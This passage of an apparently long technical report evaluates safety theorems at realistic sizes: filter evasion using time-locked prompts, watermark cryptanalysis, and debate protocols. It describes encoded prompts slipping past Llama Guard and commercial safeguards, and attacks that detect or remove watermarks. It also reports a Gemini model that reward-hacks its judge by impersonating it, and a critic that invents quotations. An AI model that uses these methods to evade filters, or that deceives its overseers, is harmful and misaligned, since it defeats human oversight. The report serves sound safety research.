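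In the formal version, the puzzle takes 2^λ squarings. At λ = 128 the FPGA would need about 10^24 years, so no recipient could open it. Ball and colleagues note that fewer squarings also work. A recipient who knows n and has a day could use the FPGA to solve a puzzle of 1.2 trillion squarings, far more than a filter could do in the few seconds before the user expects an answer (own arithmetic). But the disguise would again leave the recipient with at least 100 million candidates for n, unless the recipient shares a key with the model.

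The theorem matters only when harm is hard to recognise, because output filters are otherwise trivial to build, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. If a disguised prompt leads to openly harmful instructions, an output filter can still stop them, unless the model disguises its answer as well.

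Another defence is to reword each prompt before it reaches the model. Even light rewording would probably destroy the hidden request, because the altered model needs the exact words to recover the random numbers. The theorem about rewriting avoids this problem by using a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in text that the model can still detect after the permitted edits. The model misbehaves whenever it detects the watermark. The result is only as strong as the watermark, and it requires the attacker and the model to share a key.

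### Whether a contrived model matters

These theorems all show that a bad model exists. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the time-lock theorem does not show that any deployed model is vulnerable, because the altered model is a new wrapper built around the original. Ball and colleagues stress that the altered model needs no secret shared with the user, so anyone can exploit it. But someone still has to build a model that looks for puzzles in innocent-looking prompts. Ordinary training does not reward a model for searching a prompt's wording for a 2,048-bit number and squaring it millions of times.

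The 2025 paper acknowledges that its model may be contrived and defends it with an example from computer security. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from an Ethereum contract by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. But that contract already existed and held money, whereas nobody has found a trained model with the behaviour that the time-lock theorem requires. The example is therefore a good reason to look for such a model, but only weak evidence that one exists.

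Ball and colleagues have a better reply for regulators. A regulator that requires a filter without seeing the model's weights needs one that works for every model, so a single counterexample rules out such a guarantee. This argument is persuasive if the developer might be dishonest, but less relevant to a company that trained its own model and wants to stop its customers from misusing it.

The ICLR paper also tests real filters. Of 1,097 harmful test prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 34 per cent in plain text and between 66 and 88 per cent in simple encodings. ShieldGemma, a smaller filter from Google, let through 79 per cent in plain text and between 78 and 92 per cent in the encodings. The filters' input also contained the decoded request, so they failed because they misclassified the text, not because they lacked the computing power to decode it.

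Jaiden Fairoze and others later got encoded requests past the safeguards of several commercial models. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze told the magazine Quanta in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*. These attacks show that a capable model can decode requests its filter misses. They do not require a model that can solve puzzles, and a provider could stop many of them by improving the filter.

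### Can intelligence be separated from judgment?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, meaning that a powerful model cannot be made safe by leaving decisions about harm to an external filter. They argue that a filter as capable as the model would be just as hard to align, and would be pointless because we could use it instead of the model. A weaker filter is subject to the limits in their theorems. On the same grounds, they criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to use "Scientist AIs", which explain the world but pursue no goals, as guardrails for AI agents.

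The theorems support the narrower conclusion that a filter can fail because it lacks computing time or a secret. In the time-lock construction, a desktop processor can supply the time needed to open the puzzle, which takes no intelligence. The filter then checks a plain request and can be as small as before. In the versions with keys, a more intelligent filter would still lack the secret.

The ICLR paper's claim that resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability does not follow from a theorem about filters that take fewer than t^ε steps. Ball and colleagues give Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, as an example of a filter much smaller than the models it guards. Compared with a model with 70 billion parameters, it uses about t^0.93 operations per token, and a filter a hundredth of the model's size would use t^0.82 (own arithmetic). If ε is 0.8,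 the theorem covers neither filter. In the versions with keys, matching the model's resources would not help the filter at all.

The advice to give government auditors access to the weights is sensible, because a filter that checks only prompts and answers cannot rule out a hidden key. But access does not guarantee that the auditors will find one, since a dishonest developer with the resources to obfuscate the model could hide the key from them too.

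## Undetectable watermarks and the parameters that were attacked

The theorem about prompt-rewriting filters relied on a watermark, a hidden pattern that survives edits. A watermark usually lets someone with a secret key tell AI-generated text from human writing. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, defined a watermark as undetectable if no efficient user without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even after many queries of the user's choice. So such a user can't notice any loss of quality.

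The definition also requires soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the detector almost never flags text written independently of the key. Completeness means that it detects a watermarked response whose empirical entropy is high enough. Empirical entropy is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives that response. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, that answer has no entropy, and any change made to mark it would be visible.

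The watermark by Christ and colleagues requires only one-way functions. The model writes normally until its text has enough empirical entropy. It then feeds that text and the secret key into a pseudorandom function and uses the output in place of random numbers to choose later tokens. At 4 bits of entropy per token, reaching a threshold of 128 bits takes 32 tokens. The chance that any two of 2^40 responses share an opening is then at most about 2^-49 (own arithmetic). A function built from AES can serve as the pseudorandom function, so the undetectability guarantee holds at deployed sizes.

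The detector needs long stretches of unchanged text. If someone changes 5 per cent of the bits at random, a 128-bit stretch has a 0.14 per cent chance of staying unchanged (own arithmetic). A user can also break up these stretches by asking the model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis.

### Codes that look random

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) combines encryption with error correction to make watermarks survive edits. Error correction relies on structure in the encoded messages, called codewords. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the secret key can detect that structure, and to everyone else the codewords look like random bits. The model uses a fresh codeword in place of random bits when it chooses its words, so the text contains a noisy copy of the codeword.

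The secret key is a list of r parity checks. Each check is a set of t of the n positions in a codeword, and the bits of a noiseless codeword at those positions add up to an even number. The public key is a matrix G with n rows and g columns, and every column satisfies all the checks. To make a codeword, the model adds up a random selection of columns modulo 2 and flips each bit with a fixed probability. It also adds a fixed public string, which prevents false alarms on special inputs such as all zeros. The detector counts how many checks the text satisfies, which is about half for unmarked text and more for watermarked text.

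Because of the flipped bits, telling codewords from random strings is the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, which resembles LWE with arithmetic modulo 2. G must also hide the checks, and Christ and Gunn offer two ways to ensure this. One relies on what they call the planted XOR assumption, which implies that nobody can efficiently tell G from a random matrix. The other makes G so narrow, with g proportional to (log n)^2, that it is statistically close to random. LPN must then be hard even though the secret selection of columns is very short.

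The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper made the planted XOR assumption for much wider matrices. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that a published theorem already refuted the assumption at that width, so they changed the parameters.

### Why the checks have to be sparse

If a fraction 1/2 − ε of the bits are wrong, a check on t positions holds with probability 1/2 + (2ε)^t/2. The detector works only if this probability exceeds 1/2 by more than r^(-1/4), so t can grow at most in proportion to log n. An attacker can search through all sets of t positions in polynomial time if t is constant, and in quasi-polynomial time if t is proportional to log n.

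In a text of 1,024 tokens that carry one bit each, with t = 10, there are about 2^78 sets of ten positions. Tabulating half-sized sets, as in the earlier sparse parity example, cuts the search to about 2^43 steps, ignoring noise. Noise does not hinder an attacker who has the public key, because G satisfies the checks exactly. The key also contains about a thousand checks, and the attacker needs only a few. A formula from the cryptanalysis described below gives an estimate of about 2^40 operations for the attack, which is trivial for an AI chip. Even with so little security, the detector tolerates only 5 per cent wrong bits. Checks on three positions would tolerate 15 per cent but leave only 2^27 sets to search (own arithmetic).

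Longer texts help, but the proof may still guarantee nothing. Christ and Gunn explain their second approach with a simplified construction, in which the first 1 per cent of the rows of G are random and each later row is the sum of t − 1 of those. By a standard lemma, each later row is within statistical distance 2^(−(μ−g)/2) of random, where g is the number of columns and μ is the logarithm of the number of possible sums. At n = 2^17 and t = 14, μ is about 102. Summed over all the rows, the bound is at least 1, and therefore vacuous, when g is 68 or more. If g is smaller, an attacker can try every selection of columns, since there are fewer than 2^68. No choice of g therefore gives a useful guarantee for this construction at this size (own arithmetic).

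### What the cryptanalysis found

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, were the first to attack these codes at specific sizes. They studied Christ and Gunn's text watermark and the image watermark from *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, which is built on the same code. Christ and Gunn had set the security parameter equal to n and given no numbers for a real model. Wang and colleagues therefore chose n = 2^17 as a generous limit for text, enough for 4,096 tokens of 32 bits each, and varied t from 3 to 14. For images they used the published n = 2^14, with t from 3 to 7. They took the logarithm of the number of possible checks as the claimed security, as the image scheme does.

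The table gives some of their estimates. The detection figures are for the computation an attacker needs to detect the watermark by recovering part of the secret key from the public key.

| Watermark | Positions per check | Claimed security | Operations to detect | Operations to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 48 bits | 2^21 | 2^72 |
| Text | 7 | 107 bits | 2^52 | 2^74 |
| Text | 14 | 202 bits | 2^100 | 2^73 |
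| Image | 3 | 39 bits | 2^22 | 2^57 |
| Image | 7 | 86 bits | 2^45 | 2^49 |

The lowest estimate is 2^21.3, slightly below the 2^22 in the paper's abstract. The last row is more damaging, because the image paper had suggested t = 7 for cryptographic undetectability. A neural network trained for the image paper failed to spot the watermark, but that was weak evidence of security, since a single AI chip can easily perform 2^45 operations.

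Wang and colleagues conclude that their attacks undermine the claimed guarantees in every practically feasible setting. This is too strong for detection in text, where an attacker at t = 14 would need 2^100 operations and a table of about 2^92 entries (own arithmetic), which is out of reach. The conclusion is fairer for removal, which takes 2^73 bit operations, less than the roughly 2^76 logic gates an AI chip can evaluate in a day. Removal probably needs even fewer operations than that. Linear algebra on all n positions accounts for a factor of 2^51, and restricting it to g positions would cut the total at t = 14 to about 2^45 (own arithmetic). However, the attacker must repeat this work for every text.

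Another weakness is that a shortcut in key generation can give a public key two identical rows, which makes two positions in every codeword agree too often. For text, this happens with nearly every key at t = 3 or 4, but with only about one in 830,000 at t = 7. A provider can check for identical rows before using a key.

A provider can also keep the "public" key secret, which would block the attacks that need the least computation. Wang and colleagues don't estimate the computation needed to attack the scheme in that case. Christ and Gunn note that exhaustive search needs only a large sample of outputs, so checks on a constant number of positions would still be insecure.

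The cryptanalysis also corrected a small algebraic error in Christ and Gunn's upper limit on t. The error makes no difference asymptotically, but at n = 2^17 with 10 per cent of bits wrong, the original formula allows t = 14 and the corrected one allows only t = 10. This lowers the estimated work needed to detect the watermark from 2^100 to 2^73 (my calculation from the published estimates).

### Tests on real models and proposed repairs

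Wang and colleagues tested the detection attacks on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator. They made 128 keys for each setting and 16 texts or images for each key. With t = 3, they recovered part of the key every time. They then recognised 61 per cent of watermarked texts and 93 per cent of watermarked images, with no false alarms. With t = 4, they recognised 98 per cent of watermarked texts. The image attack also worked when the attacker had a related model instead of the original.

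The removal test used 100 images with t = 3. The watermark disappeared from 67 images when each colour value could change by up to 8 out of 255, and from 96 when the limit was 16. The test appears to have started from the codeword that the 2^57 search would recover, so it tested the image editing but not the search.

They propose a slower way to generate keys that makes identical rows very unlikely, and more noise in the image watermark. The remaining fix is a longer code. For 128 bits of security against detection, the code length n has to be at least about 2^20 with t = 15, or 2^32 with t = 9. For security against removal, n has to exceed 2^24 whatever t is, which is more than 932,000 tokens at 18 bits per token (own arithmetic). The largest image representation they consider has only 2^16 positions. They suggest that image watermarks might give up undetectability and aim only for robustness.

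Christ and Gunn's theorem allows quasi-polynomial attacks, so none of this contradicts it. But at the output lengths Wang and colleagues considered, no choice of t gives 128 bits of security against both detection and removal.

### What later designs assume

*Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) shows that pseudorandom codes that tolerate a constant rate of errors cannot be built from generic tools such as one-way functions or public-key encryption if the construction uses them only as black boxes. Designers therefore cannot use AES or another well-studied cipher in this way, and need more specific assumptions, whose hardness is more difficult to estimate.

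*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) describes a code made by secretly shuffling the positions of an ordinary error-correcting code and relabeling the symbols at each one. Security depends on the shuffled code looking random. Christ and Gunn described a simpler version for bits in 2024, but warned that it generally rested on ad hoc conjectures and that it fails for some codes.

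Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed an undetectable watermark that survives a constant fraction of insertions, substitutions and deletions, even if an adversary chooses them. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, object that it requires the vocabulary to grow polynomially with the security parameter λ. DeepSeek's vocabulary of 152,064 tokens is about 128^2.46 by my arithmetic, so a requirement of λ^3 would rule out λ = 128 if the hidden constants are one.

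Wang and Shang's proof that their own watermark is undetectable assumes that a sparse version of LPN is hard. They also built a faster version and tested it on LLaMA-3B and Mistral-7B, but the proof does not cover that version.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) addresses forgery. Soundness guarantees only that the detector will not flag text written independently of the key, so someone who has seen watermarked text might forge a watermark on harmful text to frame the model's owner. The paper's design combines digital signatures with hash functions that can recognise similar inputs, so that the detector accepts only text close to something the model wrote, except with negligible probability.

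All four designs state undetectability asymptotically, as a function of λ. For a text of a given length, the bound cannot yet be computed.

### How much text a watermark needs

Even without an attacker, a text may have too little entropy to carry the codeword. In Christ and Gunn's method, if the model gives the less likely value of a bit probability p, the text's bit differs from the codeword's with probability 1/2 − p. The two bits always match when both values are equally likely, but they differ 40 per cent of the time when one value has a probability of 90 per cent.

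Wang and colleagues found that this defeats the text watermark in practice. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random as it is raised. At 1.0 and 1.2, the owner's detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4, it found the watermark in 60 per cent of texts, but the text often mixed languages. At 1.6 and above, the text was nearly unreadable. They ran their attacks on text generated at 1.8.

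A rough calculation explains the failure. With 1,024 tokens of 18 bits and t = 3, the detector tolerates 22 per cent wrong bits. The model had already flipped 10 per cent by design, so word choice could flip only about 15 per cent. Staying within that limit requires at least 12.5 bits of entropy per token, out of a possible 17.2. At 4 bits per token, the published detection rule would need about 900 million tokens. A less cautious rule, with a threshold of five standard deviations, would need at least 44,000 (own arithmetic).

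Christ and Gunn also mention assigning one random bit to each token, which uses the entropy better. If p averages 0.3, about 2,100 tokens are enough under the less cautious rule. But the code then has only 2,100 positions, so an attacker has about 2^30 sets of three positions to search (own arithmetic).

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, proved a limit that applies to every statistical watermark. Let α be the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and Q(x) the probability that the model writes x. If the watermark does not change these probabilities, the detector misses watermarked text with probability at least

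Σ max(Q(x) − α, 0)

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" or "no", each with probability 1/2, and α is one in a million. The detector then misses at least 99.9998 per cent of watermarked answers. Letting the watermark distort the model's probabilities lowers this limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions.

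This bound has no security parameter or hidden constants, so it applies directly to any model. It falls to zero when no text has a probability above the false-alarm rate α. At a rate of one in a million, that takes 20 bits of entropy, or 5 tokens at 4 bits each (own arithmetic). But the bound does not require the watermark to survive edits or stay hidden from a user who compares many responses, which is why pseudorandom codes need much more text.

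## Debate between two models at realistic sizes

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to supervise AI systems that can do more than their supervisors. Two models argue about a question, a human judge who may be unable to answer it alone picks the winner, and training rewards that model. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

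The debate theorem treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge reaches the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, which *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* notes is unrealistic for machine-learning models.

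In a simple protocol, one debater, Alice, claims that a program with 100 bits of memory outputs "yes" after 2^100 steps. She states what the memory contains halfway through. The other debater, Bob, says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. The judge reads only about 10,000 bits, but Alice has to run the program for 2^99 steps to make her first statement, which would take an AI chip 20 million years (own arithmetic, one operation per step). If neither debater can do this, the theorem does not determine who wins, so it gives no bound for a model with a known amount of compute.

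### Arguments written out in full

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) replaced the all-powerful debaters with efficient ones. In their protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and still beats a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. They model human judgement as an oracle, which the best-known theorems about a single prover don't allow. A debater's query to the oracle represents the model predicting what a person would answer, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

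In the simplest version, Alice writes out all T steps of the computation, Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol also allows cross-examination, in which the judge and debaters can question separate copies of each debater. The table gives the bounds, where O(...) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets, S is the program's memory in bits, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to noise in people's answers.

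| Protocol | Time for each honest debater | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent judgement, no cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Consistent judgement, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Noisy judgement, cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound with no hidden constant on how much the judge must read when the computation involves no human judgement. To settle a debate about a circuit of s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Bob's message gives the position of the disputed gate, and the judge then reads the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For 2^20 gates, about a million, the bound is 23 bits. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and Alice still has to write down the value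 of every gate.

Writing out the full argument is the main burden in doubly-efficient debate. An argument with 2^20 steps of 50 tokens each takes 52 million tokens, while several commercial models offer a context of about a million, enough for 20,000 steps. The debaters can work within this limit if each step relies on only a few earlier ones, because Alice can write the argument in pieces and Bob can check each step alongside the ones it uses. At 100 tokens a second, Alice needs six days to write the whole argument, and at 10 dollars per million tokens, it costs about 520 dollars. These figures are this report's own arithmetic, and the price is illustrative.

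That is feasible for an important question. Finding an argument whose every step people could check is harder. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If such an argument exists and people judge its steps consistently, the guarantee holds at the sizes of deployed models.

### The cost of noisy judgement

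People do not always agree, so the 2023 paper also covers an oracle that answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. If no probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the whole computation outputs "yes" changes by less than Kδ, where K is the computation's Lipschitz constant. A conclusion that needs 1,000 nearly certain judgements all to come out "yes" has a K of about 1,000. In the worst case K grows in proportion to T, and the theorem saves much human time only if K is much smaller than √T.

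At each step of the protocol, Alice states the probability of a "yes". If Bob objects, the judge collects 192 · ⌈150K⌉² · ln 100 human judgements of that step and compares their average with Alice's figure. Even at K = 1, this is about 20 million judgements, which would take one person 28 working years at 10 seconds each. With that many judgements, people could judge every step of a million-step argument 19 times (own arithmetic).

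This number is high partly because the proof is loose. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, reduces it to 3.3 million judgements. But the theorem guarantees the right verdict with a probability of only 60 per cent, so a judge who wants 99 per cent has to take the majority of about 130 debates (own arithmetic). With noisy judgement, the number of human queries is constant in theory but impractically large at this size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean, with somewhat different constants, and advise readers to trust those if in doubt.

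### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters could avoid writing everything out by expanding only the part they disagree about, which is called recursive debate. In a debate about software, for example, Bob might claim that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces through the function, Bob disputes one line of the trace, and eventually the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, shows that natural attempts to use recursive debate with efficient debaters run into the obfuscated arguments problem.

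A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from Beth Barnes. Let x be the product of two large random primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that it is not. Alice nevertheless divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor x to find out which, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that.

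If Bob picks an interval at random each time and Alice divides it again, the judge eventually checks a single number. If x has 2,048 bits, the chance that this number is a factor of x is below 2^-1000 (own arithmetic). Alice therefore almost always wins with a claim that both debaters know is false.

Obfuscated arguments were a problem in practice before anyone had a theory of them. Barnes reported in 2020 that they had arisen unplanned in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that training may tend towards obfuscation in some settings.

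### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate addresses this problem by asking Bob only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one. Alice then has to show where Bob's probabilities are wrong. The debate has d rounds of recursion, and Alice splits a claim into q subclaims in each round.

1. Alice answers the question with "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". A trusted random draw turns this probability into a "yes" or "no", and Alice receives a small reward if it matches Alice's answer.
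2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and lists q subclaims whose answers would settle the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives an answer to each subclaim, and a fixed rule works out what they imply for the claim. If Bob's new probabilities disagree with the old one in the direction that Alice named, Alice gains on average. If they disagree in the other direction, Alice loses.
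5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last round, so the reward for a correct answer at the start is only 1/ρ^(d+1).

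In the factoring example, Bob can now assign each of the q intervals a 1/q chance of containing a factor. Alice cannot tell which interval contains one, so whichever one Alice picks, Bob's probability is probably off by only 1/q. After another split it is off by at most 1/q², so the trick barely helps Alice.

The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a claim is true only when both of its subclaims are, ρ is 2, because an error in either subclaim can make the claim's answer wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies find effective. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4.

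Stability and growing stakes together prevent Bob from lying early and telling the truth later. Suppose Bob's first probability is off by ε. To avoid losing in the next round, he must make at least one subclaim's probability wrong by ε/ρ or more, and Alice picks the subclaim with the largest error. The error can shrink by a factor of ρ in each round, but the stakes grow by the same factor. Bob gains at most ε/ρ^(d+1) from the first lie and loses at least ε/ρ^d when a person finally judges.

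### The corrected theorem

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The corrected theorem sets the ratio between successive stakes to exactly ρ and requires stability for errors of every size at every claim the debate might reach. The introduction still mentions a stability condition with two parameters, ε and ρ, but the theorem uses only ρ.

The completeness half concerns an honest Alice. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, Alice's expected payoff is at least

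1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, however powerful. The soundness half concerns any Alice, honest or not. There is a Bob who keeps Alice's average payoff to at most

P/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P is the proportion of questions that Alice answers correctly. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate can call Alice's model once. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers.

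Soundness does not require Alice's argument to be stable. If the argument is fragile or obfuscated, Bob can still limit Alice's payoff, so the protocol is no less safe. It is less useful, though, because Alice may be unable to win even when arguing for the truth.

### A million-step argument in numbers

This example uses an argument with 2^20 steps that is correct only if every step is correct. Alice splits it in half 20 times, so q = 2, d = 20 and ρ = 2. The question is n = 1,000 bits long, and the target error is 0.01. The figures here are this report's own calculations, with hidden constants set to one.

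An honest Alice who is always right earns 2^-21, or about one two-millionth. An Alice who is always wrong should earn nothing, so 2^-21 is the whole payoff gap that training has to work with. Bob must keep η to a hundredth of the gap, about 4.8 × 10^-9. The bound on Bob's size is then

2 · 2^6 · 1,000 · 20² / (4.8 × 10^-9)² ≈ 2 × 10^24 calls to Alice's model.

With a model of 70 billion parameters and one token per call, this takes 3 × 10^35 operations, the compute of 300 million frontier training runs. The constants in the proof would multiply that number of operations by about 40. Checking every step of the argument would take only a million calls.

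The payoff gap is also hard to measure. If payoffs vary by about 1 from one debate to the next, the average of N debates is off by about 1/√N, so it takes about 2^42, or 4 × 10^12, debates to detect a difference of 2^-21. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs fewer debates to get a useful signal, on the order of ρ^d, which is about a million here. Their estimate fits a case in which nearly all debates have a payoff of zero and one in a million has a large payoff. Naive recursive debate does just as well in this example, because a Bob who picks halves at random finds the false step once in 2^20 debates.

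A second theorem shows that if training reaches an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, the share of correct answers is above 1 − 5ε, where ε is the target error. In such an equilibrium, Alice's strategy does nearly as well as possible, given that Bob will respond to it nearly as well as possible. A target error of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that more than 95 per cent of answers are correct.

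This theorem's conditions are very strict at this size. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim on all but at most one question in 210 million, and the argument can be unstable on at most the same fraction of questions. Training must also come within 4.8 × 10^-9 of the equilibrium payoff.

### Shallower and more redundant arguments

The bound improves if the argument has fewer levels or more redundant evidence. Suppose each claim rests on three subclaims and is true if at least two of them are. If all three are true, the claim fails only if two of them fail together, and ρ is 1.5. If a claim rests on two true subclaims and either is enough to make it true, ρ is 1, the lowest possible value. The table shows the effect for n = 1,000 and a target error of 0.01, as before (own arithmetic, with hidden constants set to one).

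| What a true claim needs | Rounds d | Steps at the bottom | ρ | Payoff gap | Debates to measure the gap | Bound on Bob's size, in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 subclaims | 20 | 1 million | 2 | 1/2,097,152 | 4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Both of 2 subclaims | 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1/2,048 | 4 million | 5 × 10^17 |
| Both of 2 subclaims | 5 | 32 | 2 | 1/64 | 4,096 | 10^14 |
| A majority of 3, all true | 13 | 1.6 million | 1.5 | 1/292 | 85,000 | 2 × 10^17 |
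| A majority of 10, all true | 6 | 1 million | 2 | 1/128 | 16,000 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Either of 2, both true | 20 | 1 million | 1 | 1 | a few | 5 × 10^11 |

With a million debates, we could measure the payoff gap for an argument of 512 steps at ρ = 2, or 43 million steps if every level is a majority of three. Distinguishing an Alice who is right 99 per cent of the time from one who is always right takes 10,000 times as many debates, because their payoffs differ by only a hundredth of the gap.

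The bound on Bob's size is still too large to be practical. Since η shrinks with ρ^(d+1) and the bound depends on 1/η², the bound grows like ρ^(2d). The full argument has q^d steps, so a debate can need fewer calls than the argument has steps only if ρ² is less than q. This never happens with ρ = 2 and q = 2. With a majority of three, the bound for a whole debate falls below the number of steps only when the argument has about 10^65 steps. Even with ρ = 1 and q = 2, the argument must have about 10^14 steps (own derivation, same assumptions).

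Redundancy also introduces a new risk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by taking votes over many pieces of evidence, but this works only if the pieces are independent. If ten studies share the same flawed data, they may all be wrong. The protocol does not check independence, so safety here depends on someone establishing it in another way.

Mathematical proofs are typically fragile, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for empirical ones, which usually rest on several kinds of evidence.

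The soundness bound is vacuous in the sense of step 7 for the million-step example, because nobody could build a Bob of that size. But it is only an upper bound. A Bob of 2 × 10^24 calls would be enough, and a smaller one might be too. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability, then corrects, one at a time, the mistakes that Alice could exploit. It doesn't use any relationships between the questions. A trained model can learn patterns that apply to many claims at once, so it may need vastly fewer calls. Size aside, nobody can build the Bob in the proof, because each correction requires the true answers.

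### Experiments with language-model debaters

Experiments with language models have tested much simpler debates, in which the debaters discuss a whole answer for a few turns without splitting it into subclaims or assigning probabilities to them. These experiments show whether an opponent helps a weak judge, but they don't measure ρ or how much compute a good estimator needs.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of debate as a training method. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether the answer was right. The model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Partway through training,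 about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob and was rewarded for convincing the judge that Alice was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not collapse. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. Debate closed 45 per cent of the fairly small gap between the last two figures. The lasting accuracy matters more than this gain, because without correct answers nobody knows when to stop training.

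Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew long and Bob won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply improved the judge's decisions. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

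The theorems leave out this problem because they define the correct answer by the oracle's answers. In the million-step example, the final human judgement has a stake of 1. If Alice can foresee a single mistake by the judge that Bob cannot, it can earn her two million times the payoff for an honest answer (own arithmetic).

Without any training, a critic can help a judge, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims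 instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

In theory, Bob should be trained to respond to Alice as well as possible. The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for the effect of such training by generating many solutions and critiques for each question and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the best critiques brought no further measurable gain. The test covered only 28 questions, and the group suggests that they may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

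In the same experiment, each question took 52,500 calls to the debaters and cost about 500 dollars, with replies included. At that price per call, the 2 × 10^24 calls in the bound on Bob's size would cost about 2 × 10^22 dollars (own arithmetic).

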